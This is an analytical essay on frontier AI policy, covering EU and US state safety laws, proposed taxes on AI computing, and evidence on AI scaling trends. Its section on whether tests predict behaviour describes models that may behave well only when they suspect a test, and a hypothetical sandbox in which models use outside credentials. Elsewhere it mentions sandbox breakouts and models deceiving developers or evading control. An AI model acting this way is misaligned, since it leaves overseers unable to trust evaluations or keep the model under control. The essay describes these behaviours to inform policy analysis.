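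The EU AI Act's *Article 51* puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 33 times GPT-3's total. Evidence about the model can override this threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

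Developers can make a small model by training it to imitate a large one, or by storing the large model's parameters with fewer bits. Under its guidelines, the Commission also counts the compute used to make the large model when it decides whether the small one is general-purpose. Otherwise a developer could avoid the law by shrinking a model.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission says the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. If those fail, the office can demand documents, and if the documents are not enough, it can test the model itself, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase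 Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

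A large fine on an American developer would be politically risky. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would face consequences. Soares notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a way to show that they comply, while Meta has not.

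### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), and New York and Illinois have copied much of it. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers *frontier developers*, defined as those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That would take 10,000 H100s almost four months at full speed. The count includes later refinement, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards exceeds the threshold. Most duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

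A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
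- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The developer must follow its framework, review it every year and justify any major change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this on the day of release, so the public may get no advance warning. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models inside the company. This duty is useful because a developer can use a powerful model internally long before any customer sees it.

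The law makes each company write its own safety standard instead of setting how safe a model has to be, and it lets the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation of that standard. A company that promises little therefore has a lower risk of penalties than one that promises a lot, although it has to publish its promises.

The penalties also apply only to large developers. Suppose a start-up has raised billions of dollars and trained a model above the threshold, but earned only $100 million last year. It would have to report safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the state couldn't fine it for failing to do so.

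New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it used compute to decide which developers were large. An amendment cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main remaining difference from California's law is the reporting deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also creates a state office, funded by large developers, to handle the reports.

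The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law has the same 72-hour deadline, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states requires.

### Government access before release

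Federal agencies can examine some models before their release, but only if developers agree. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order has no penalties, and it rules out reading its terms as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

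The government has also acted outside this framework. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours and restored them gradually after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. At about the same time, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide a model is too dangerous. Their request is fair, because companies can't prepare to meet unpublished standards.

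Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026)). A company that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But the NSA could only offer guidance, not block a release, so a developer could still sell a dangerous model unchanged after the 21 days. The bill will lapse in January, like Warner's data-centre bill.

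| Measure | Whom it covers | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
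| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million in the text the state Senate passed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Voluntary | None |
| Secure AI Act | Models that perform highly on tasks posing serious risks to security, health or safety | Bill | None stated; at least $100,000 a day |

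### FLOP counts inside behaviour rules

Four of the six measures in the table use a compute threshold to help decide whom they cover. The three states rely on it most, and their laws exclude a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous it is. The same model is above Europe's threshold, and the Commission could designate an even smaller one. California's legislators acknowledged this weakness in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

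Legislators accept the weakness of compute thresholds because a developer can plan how much compute it will use before training, but can't be sure what the model will be able to do until afterwards. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the threshold, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A FLOP count does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because regulators mostly rely on developers' own figures.

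The Secure AI Act and the executive order look at a model's capability instead of its FLOP count. Warner's bill covers a model that performs at a high level on dangerous tasks or that someone could modify to do so. This fits the concern much better, but it leaves the hard work to whoever designs the tests. The bill gives that job to a new board under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and lets the board revise the tests over time, so a developer could learn late that the law covers its model.

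The EU expects its number to go out of date. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because better algorithms or more efficient hardware have changed what a given amount of compute can do. (How well compute predicts capability would itself depend on the kind of slowdown.)

A government that regulates models still has to measure compute. To enforce a compute threshold without trusting developers' figures, it would need cloud companies' billing records or chips that count their own operations, which are the tools that advocates of hardware controls want to build.

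### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Behaviour rules depend on tests, and a model may act differently when it is being tested. This is a serious problem, especially for behaviour tests. A *capability test* measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a simulated company network. Success is strong evidence of the ability, but failure proves less, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model, or it may have held back. A *behaviour test* measures whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. Testers might put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, leave a way out and count how often it escapes. The count is a good guide to real use only if the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

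Recent models often write in their reasoning before acting that they may be in a test. Suppose a developer puts an old model and its successor in the same sandbox. The old model uses login credentials from outside the sandbox in 40 percent of scenarios and the new one in 3 percent, but the new one also writes more often that it may be in a test.

The fall from 40 to 3 percent could mean that the developer trained the new model better, or that the model behaves well when it suspects a test. The percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

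This weakens some laws more than others. The executive order and the Secure AI Act rely mainly on capability tests, which are more robust. California's frameworks and the EU's systemic-risk duties also cover loss of control, which depends largely on what a model will choose to do. Hardware controls and taxes avoid this problem because a model that suspects it is being tested can't change the number of chips in a building, but counting chips doesn't show whether the model is safe.

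### Audits, incident reports, whistleblowers and liability

Defenders of behaviour rules reply that the laws don't have to rely on tests alone. Illinois will send in auditors. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

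An audit of this kind checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. This can expose a company that skipped its tests, but it doesn't improve the tests. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, a familiar problem in financial auditing. According to DLA Piper (2026), a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors. That seems a sensible addition.

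Incident reports are a more direct answer, because they record what models do in use. Their value depends on what counts as an incident. In California and New York, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, that might not count, though it could if the model had deceived its developer and greatly raised the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would drop the injury requirement and make developers report incidents within 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, it would cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. We would learn more under the broader definition, because near misses are far more common than disasters.

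Employees may know about problems that neither tests nor auditors find. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

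Illinois has similar protections, while New York's act has none. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring them.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, doesn't require anyone to predict how a model will behave. It also gives a developer a reason to test honestly, because a flattering test result won't protect it from having to pay for harm. The state laws add little liability. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's act gives victims no new right to sue. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but they have to prove that the model caused the harm, and New York's act lets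 developers argue that someone else was at fault. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability is a weak deterrent against the catastrophes these laws define.

Regulating models and their behaviour suits smaller-scale harms with an identifiable victim. Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act would let people sue when someone uses their likeness in AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

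## The case against special taxes on AI computing

Many economists think AI companies should pay the same taxes as any other business. They often accept that AI could reduce tax revenue from wages, and some expect it to, but they would rather tax consumption or company profits than computing. This view is compatible with supporting export controls on chips or safety tests for models.

### Taxing what people buy instead of what companies use

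The main theoretical argument is production efficiency, a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It implies that a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume or earn, rather than what companies buy to produce something else.

Suppose a company can translate a manual with $100 of computing or $104 of human work, and the results are equally good. With no tax, it uses computing. A 10 percent tax on computing raises the cost of that option to $110, so the company pays for human work instead. The translation then uses $4 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government instead puts a 10 percent tax on the finished translation, whichever method is used, the company still chooses computing and the government collects about $10.

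This argument needs strong assumptions. The government must be able to tax every final product and every kind of work at any rate. Markets must be competitive, and no company can keep large untaxed profits. Production can't harm outsiders, as pollution does. The translator must be able to find other work worth about $104; otherwise, using a human costs the economy less than that.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply the result to AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. Chips and data centres are capital, and investors will build them only if they expect at least a normal return, which is enough to make the risk and the wait worthwhile. Anything above that is a *rent*. A tax on the normal return discourages building, but a tax on rents doesn't, because the project would go ahead anyway. They would therefore tax AI services when consumers buy them, exempt business use, and tax rents heavily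 where governments can identify them. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares taxing AI hardware to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

A consumption tax would reach AI fortunes without taxing chips. Under a 25 percent tax, $100 of goods costs $125, so wages and existing savings both lose a fifth of their purchasing power. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. Someone with $10 million of AI shares would pay the tax only when they spent the money.

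The United States has no national consumption tax of this kind, and Korinek and Lockwood concede that taxing capital can be a second-best option where consumption taxes are limited. Production efficiency is a good reason to prefer a consumption tax to a compute tax, but it doesn't show that a small compute tax is worse than more government borrowing or higher wage taxes, which may be the real alternatives in Congress.

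### When a tax on machines can make sense

Some economists studying taxes on robots, which raise the same problem as taxes on computing, have found exceptions to production efficiency. These exceptions mostly arise when a government can't tax each kind of worker differently. A tax office knows how much someone earns, but not whether a machine could do their job. If machines push down routine workers' wages, the government can tax high earners more and redistribute the money, but this discourages high earners from working. A tax on machines narrows the wage gap directly, so the government can rely less on income tax, though it wastes some resources, as in the translation example.

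Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that it is best to tax robots only until today's routine workers, who are too far into their careers to retrain, have retired. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derived a formula for the best tax in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, based on how robots affect wages at different income levels. Concern about inequality can justify a tax, but the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is still rising.

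Korinek has also written with Joseph Stiglitz about using taxes to steer inventors towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood say this works when redistributing money is costly, but stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

These arguments support a temporary tax during a transition rather than a permanent one to replace revenue from wage taxes. Representative Casar's token tax, with a rate tied to unemployment, comes closest to a temporary tax.

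### Taxing AI like any other business

The Tax Foundation bases its objections on neutrality, the principle that taxes shouldn't favour one kind of investment over another. Walczak argues in *State Taxation of Data Centers* that sales taxes shouldn't fall on business equipment, whether the business is a data centre, a shop or an insurance agency. By this standard, Virginia's exemption for servers is correct tax treatment, not a subsidy. Walczak objects when a state offers such an exemption only to companies that promise jobs or a minimum investment, because other businesses then pay a tax that he thinks no business should pay.

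The foundation defends immediate deductions for equipment in the same way. Suppose a company buys a server for $100 and deducts the full cost at once. At the 21 percent federal rate, the deduction saves $21, so the company has put in $79 of its own money. If the server brings in $105 a year later, the company pays $22.05 in tax and keeps $82.95, a 5 percent return on its $79, which is the same return it would have earned with no tax. If the server brings in $200, the government collects $42, twice the $21 it gave up. The government is in effect a 21 percent partner that takes a share of exceptional profits without discouraging ordinary projects.

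Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson conclude in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that existing taxes on profits, capital gains and property are likely to apply to any exceptional returns from AI. These taxes work less well when a company borrows to buy servers. If it deducts both the interest and the cost of the servers, it can make money after tax on a project that only breaks even before tax. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax rate on debt-financed investment can therefore be negative. A strict believer in tax neutrality should want to end one of the two deductions for every industry.

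The current tax system already treats people and machines differently, as Senator Warren complains. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht (2026) would fix that before creating a new tax. But he also opposes taxing capital, so the fix consistent with his view is to lower payroll taxes, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is more concerned with growth. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* points out that official projections put American labour productivity growth at only 1.4 percent a year until 2035, whereas it often exceeded 3 percent in the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap and thinks a tax would slow AI's spread, especially among small companies.

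ITIF also doubts that the tax base is in danger. Labour receives about 57 percent of national income, and ITIF calculates that tax revenue would decline only if this share fell by 5 percentage points in a single year. But a government can also get into trouble gradually. If labour's share fell by 2 points a year for ten years, each year's fall would stay below ITIF's threshold, but the share would end at 37 percent. Revenue would keep growing in dollars while shrinking as a share of the economy. ITIF would reply that nothing like this has happened before, which is true, but people who worry about AI fear that it will be different.

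ITIF cites an estimate that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation and argues that the displaced workers would find other work. Such an estimate depends on what AI can do at the time, so I wouldn't put much weight on it for the next decade.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* contrasts a compute tax with state cigarette taxes. A cigarette tax makes sense because the government wants people to smoke less, but the libertarian think tank sees computing as a foundation for medicine, translation and engineering, where less use would be a loss. It also thinks it is too early to rewrite the tax code for a future nobody can describe. If wages do shrink, it would consider consumption taxes or changes to corporate tax. Waiting has a drawback, though, because new taxes take a long time to write. Senator Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts, for example, still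 doesn't have a rate.

Albrecht goes further and asks whether governments should subsidise computing. When one company learns to make chips or models more cheaply, others benefit without paying, which is the reverse of pollution. He doesn't recommend a subsidy, because he doubts anyone could set it well and distrusts arguments from side effects in general. But the standard rules of public finance allow taxes on harmful side effects, and Korinek and Lockwood list them among the taxes worth having. So a tax on a data centre's carbon emissions would fit with most of the arguments here, provided other polluters paid it too.

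Albrecht's argument about revenue is strong. The largest companies' spending on data centres this year equals only about 2 percent of GDP. A 10 percent tax on all of it would raise roughly $70 billion if companies didn't cut back, or about $260 a year for each American adult, compared with the $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang has proposed.

The waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. Suppose data centres sell $200 billion of computing a year, and customers buy 1 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price. By the standard formula, a 3 percent tax raises about $6 billion and wastes $90 million. A 10 percent tax raises a little over three times as much but wastes $1 billion, about eleven times as much. The waste would be larger where other taxes already apply. This is a good argument against Senator Gallego's 10 percent tax, but a much weaker one against a tax of 2 or 3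 percent.

### The claim that total taxes could pass 100 percent of profit

The share of a company's profit that a receipts tax takes depends on its profit margin. A company that takes in $100 and spends $94 has a 6 percent margin, and a 3 percent receipts tax takes $3 of its $6 profit. At a 30 percent margin the same tax takes a tenth of the profit, and at a 3 percent margin it takes all of it. Lautz and colleagues give the example of a 4 percent tax that takes 40 percent of one company's net income and 200 percent of another's.

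The Cato Institute's warning about tax rates above 100 percent comes from *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel 2026). Walczak had modelled the federal, state and local taxes that an independent $1 billion data centre would pay in 12 places, assuming it takes in $220 million a year and makes $33 million before tax, a 15 percent margin. Michel added a 3 percent tax on receipts, which comes to $6.6 million, or 20 percent of pre-tax profit, in all 12 places.

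| Location | Existing taxes, share of profit | With a 3% receipts tax |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, North Carolina | 24% | 44% |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 33% | 53% |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 49% | 69% |
| Elk Grove, Illinois | 72% | 92% |
| Santa Clara County, California | 80% | 100% |

The arithmetic is right, but the result for Santa Clara depends on California's unusual rules. Santa Clara is the only one of the 12 places that charges sales tax on the equipment, which accounts for $12 million of its $26 million in existing taxes. Ten of the other eleven end up between 44 and 72 percent. Michel gets results above 100 percent in four places by lowering the margin to 10 percent.

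Several other assumptions raise the figure. Michel counts the receipts tax in full, but companies can usually deduct excise taxes from their taxable profit. If they could deduct this one at 21 percent, the total in Santa Clara would be about 95 percent. Walczak's figures also describe an established data centre whose early tax breaks have run out, but local authorities in Georgia often waive the tax on equipment for up to ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* suggests that a well-planned project can reach an "extremely low indirect tax rate" in many places.

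More importantly, Walczak's model, which uses 32 megawatts and earns about $7 million per megawatt, doesn't look much like a new AI data centre. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $24 million per megawatt a year. If a 1-gigawatt site costs roughly $11 billion a year for equipment, buildings and power, a site a tenth of the size costs $1.1 billion and has about $1.3 billion left over. A 3 percent receipts tax would be $72 million, or about 6 percent of that. The real share would be higher, though still far below 100 percent, because the estimate leaves out staff, repairs and interest, and the site's revenue will fall as its chips age.

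Michel's broader point still holds. A receipts tax falls hardest on the least profitable operators, which is awkward for a proposal aimed at the industry's richest companies. Wyden's staff would exempt small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers, but mid-sized companies with thin margins would get little help.

### Who would pay

These percentages are based on the operator paying the whole tax. In practice, it would pass some of the tax on to customers or suppliers, and how much depends on how easily each side could take its business elsewhere.

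In the short run the number of data centres is fixed. If customers already want more computing than operators can supply, operators are probably charging as much as they can, so they would have to absorb a new tax. Part of the tax would come out of economic rents, where Korinek and Lockwood think taxes do least harm. Over several years, investors would build less until prices rose enough to restore their return, and customers would then be paying the whole tax. With a 3 percent tax on receipts, for example, an operator would have to charge $103.09 to keep $100.

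Chip suppliers could also bear some of the cost. Operators who expect to keep less of their revenue will offer less for chips, and a supplier with large profit margins can afford to cut its price. Korinek and Lockwood note that if chip producers earn monopoly rents, taxing those rents directly would raise money efficiently.

Albrecht is right that the cost of a compute tax cascades through everything that uses AI, from drug research to fraud detection, but the size of that cost matters. If computing makes up half the price of the $30,000 AI service that could replace a $60,000 worker, passing on the whole 3 percent tax would add about $460. A receipts tax multiplies through a supply chain only when several companies in the chain owe it. Wyden's tax would fall mainly on data-centre operators, although its minimum tax could also reach very large companies that use data centres. The tax could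 fall twice where one operator rents space or machines from another.

A low tax would do little to slow automation, a goal the economist Simon Johnson has called a sensible use for a compute tax. In the same example, the worker costs the employer about $64,600 including payroll tax. For the AI service to cost as much, the tax on its $15,000 of computing would have to be $34,600, a rate of more than 200 percent. Few jobs are close enough to the break-even point for 3 percent to save them.

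Albrecht also thinks the burden would fall on workers. If investors can take their money elsewhere, a tax on capital leaves less equipment in the country, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. This standard argument holds where AI makes workers more productive, but where AI does their jobs instead, less of it could keep their wages up. Nobody knows which effect will be larger, and the answer will surely differ between occupations.

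Lautz and colleagues estimated for the Tax Foundation that Senator Warner's depreciation bill would make the economy less than 0.05 percent smaller in the long run, and that the smaller economy would cut the bill's ten-year revenue from $29.9 billion to $18.2 billion. Losing more than a third of the revenue is a serious weakness in a tax, but a loss of less than 0.05 percent of GDP doesn't sound like much of a threat to American AI.

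### Whether computing would move

ITIF warns that a tax would only send investment elsewhere, and says AI companies are already considering Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. To test what drives companies' choices about where to build, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over a twelve-year life in ten countries. They estimated that it would be worth roughly $10 billion in the United States.

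| Change for a 100-megawatt US site | Lost value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State loses its typical tax breaks | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| No immediate deduction for equipment | $61 million |

Speed matters most because a finished site earns so much each month. By these figures, the tax proposals now in Congress and the states would have very different effects. Warner's bill would cost the site $61 million, about as much as a one-month delay. Virginia's electricity tax adds about 9 percent to the wholesale cost of power, so it would cost the site roughly $40 million. Neither tax seems likely to drive a company out of the country.

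Phillips-Robins and colleagues didn't model a receipts tax, but their results allow a rough estimate of its effect. They found that 5 percent more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent. If losing revenue lowers the value at the same rate, a 3 percent tax that the operator absorbed would cut it by about 5 percent, or $510 million. That is close to the cost of a year's delay and exceeds the 3.5 percent advantage that the United Arab Emirates already has over the United States in the model. The relocation argument is therefore considerably stronger against a receipts tax than against the electricity taxes.

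A site that loses 5 percent of its value may still be well worth building. Companies are short of places with power, and one Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie team that anyone with power for a chip will find demand, whatever the power costs. The estimate of the Emirates' advantage also leaves out the war with Iran. In a scenario with a six-month delay, costlier construction and war insurance, the country falls 1.7 percent behind the United States. A company that wants to move abroad also has to take advanced American-designed chips with it, and exporting them to many countries now requires a US licence.

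A government could also offer developers faster permits and grid connections in exchange for tax. Cutting three months off the wait for both is worth about $178 million to the developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster reviews for projects that make commitments on clean energy, grid investment or tax, and advise governments against spending scarce public money on subsidies for such a lucrative industry.

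Evidence from American states is more direct, because states have offered different tax breaks and researchers can see where companies built. In 2019 Virginia's audit commission, JLARC, published an influential estimate in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*. It calculated that the sales tax exemption was worth 21 percent of data centres' operating costs over 20 years. It then used a general scale for predicting how companies respond to incentives to estimate that the exemption caused up to 90 percent of the activity at the data centres using it. JLARC cautioned that the scale accounted only for costs, not for other reasons for choosing a site. Company representatives ranked incentives among their top four factors, along with utility costs and skilled labour. They told JLARC again in 2024 that ending the exemption would hurt the state's ability to attract them, but they have an obvious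 interest in saying so.

Georgia's auditors first applied the 90 percent figure to their own state and then replaced it. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) used records of 34 data centres that had used or applied for Georgia's exemption, along with a national database of open, planned and partly built sites. Using a statistical model that accounted for competing tax breaks in neighbouring states, they estimated that 30 percent of construction was due to the exemption and the other 70 percent would have happened anyway. This is better evidence than the Virginia estimate because it uses data on where companies actually built. Northern Virginia might keep an even larger share without an exemption because of its long-established fibre lines.

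Whether Virginia should keep its data center tax exemption depends on whether the exemption causes 30 or 90 percent of the industry's activity in the state. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd-best* (2026) reports that the state gives up $1.9 billion a year and, by JLARC's 2025 estimate, gets back 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar. The following calculations assume that this estimate still attributes 90 percent of the activity to the exemption. If Virginia ended the exemption and 90 percent of the industry left, the state would collect $190 million in sales tax from the rest but lose about $910 million in other taxes, leaving it $720 million a year worse off. If only 30 percent left, it would collect $1.3 billion and lose about $300 million, leaving it $1 billion a year better off.

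JLARC credits the exemption with 84 jobs for each $1 million, more than any other type of state incentive except grants, which produce 137. Georgia's auditors estimate that each dollar the state gives up adds $2.86 to its economy, compared with $1.32 if the state collects the dollar and spends it on public services. Georgia's budget is still projected to lose $574 million in 2026.

A national tax should cause less movement than a state tax of the same size. A company that leaves Georgia can build in South Carolina, under the same federal law and close to the same customers. Leaving the country would be much harder, so Georgia's 30 percent looks like a high estimate for a national tax about as large as the state's exemption.

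### Taxing foreign computing and the companies that leave

Supporters of a compute tax can answer the relocation argument by proposing to tax computing where the customer is. Most American sales taxes already work this way, as Walczak explains. A shop in a high-tax state isn't at a disadvantage when it sells to customers elsewhere, because those customers pay their own state's rate.

Suppose a data centre in Texas and one in the Emirates each sell $100 of computing to an American company. If the tax depends on where the data centre is, the Texan operator owes $3 and the Emirati one owes nothing. If it depends on where the customer is, each owes $3, and moving to the Emirates saves nothing. Under the customer-based tax, the United States would collect nothing when the Texan data centre sells to a French company. That protects exports, but it gives up revenue the country could raise as the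 main host of the world's AI computing.

This is harder to run than a tax on a building in Texas. The tax office would have to collect from sellers abroad, or make American customers withhold the tax from their payments, as Wyden's staff suggest for data centres in orbit. An American developer could also avoid the tax by having a foreign affiliate rent the chips and train the model abroad, then bringing home only the finished file. Taxing AI services when Americans buy them would reach the income from that model, wherever the developer trained it. With an exemption for business customers, though, such a tax is the ordinary consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood wanted from the start, and Albrecht doesn't think it should count as a compute tax.

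Countries could also agree on a common tax. Korinek and Lockwood think the leading AI nations could drive such an agreement, which would prevent both tax avoidance and double taxation. The United States held about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, so an agreement between it and a few allies would cover most of the industry. But every country outside the agreement would gain from attracting data centres whose owners wanted to avoid the tax, and the Emirates already has the strongest position in Carnegie's model. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, so it would be asking them to accept a kind of tax it has opposed.

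In November 2026, President Trump said American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows 'tremendous tax' for US firms building data centers*. He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. He also urged American communities to welcome data centres and make the developers pay them.

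A tax like that would weaken the main practical objection to taxing computing at home, since an American company couldn't avoid tax by building abroad. But it would not be neutral, because it would penalise a data centre in Finland or Canada even where the site is cheaper or closer to its customers. It also might not keep the computing in the country. Unless the tax covered rented capacity, an American AI company could have a foreign firm build the data centre and rent the chips from it.

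## Whether AI scaling is slowing

As of December 2026, AI progress has not slowed, and by most measures capabilities are improving faster than two years ago. The supply of compute is still growing very fast, although there are good reasons to expect slower growth by 2028. Whether gains in chip efficiency are slowing depends on how you measure them.

### What each increase in compute buys

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores about 150. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Other models gained 6 points a year.

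Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Each tenfold increase therefore came with about 9 points of improvement on the older trend and about 20 points on the newer one. A slowdown in returns would lower the improvement per tenfold increase. This measure is rough, because better algorithms and heavier use of compute at inference also contributed to the gains.

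The acceleration also shows up in other measures. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fitting. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the "time horizon" that the research nonprofit METR tracks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI warns that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other skills may not have sped up as much.

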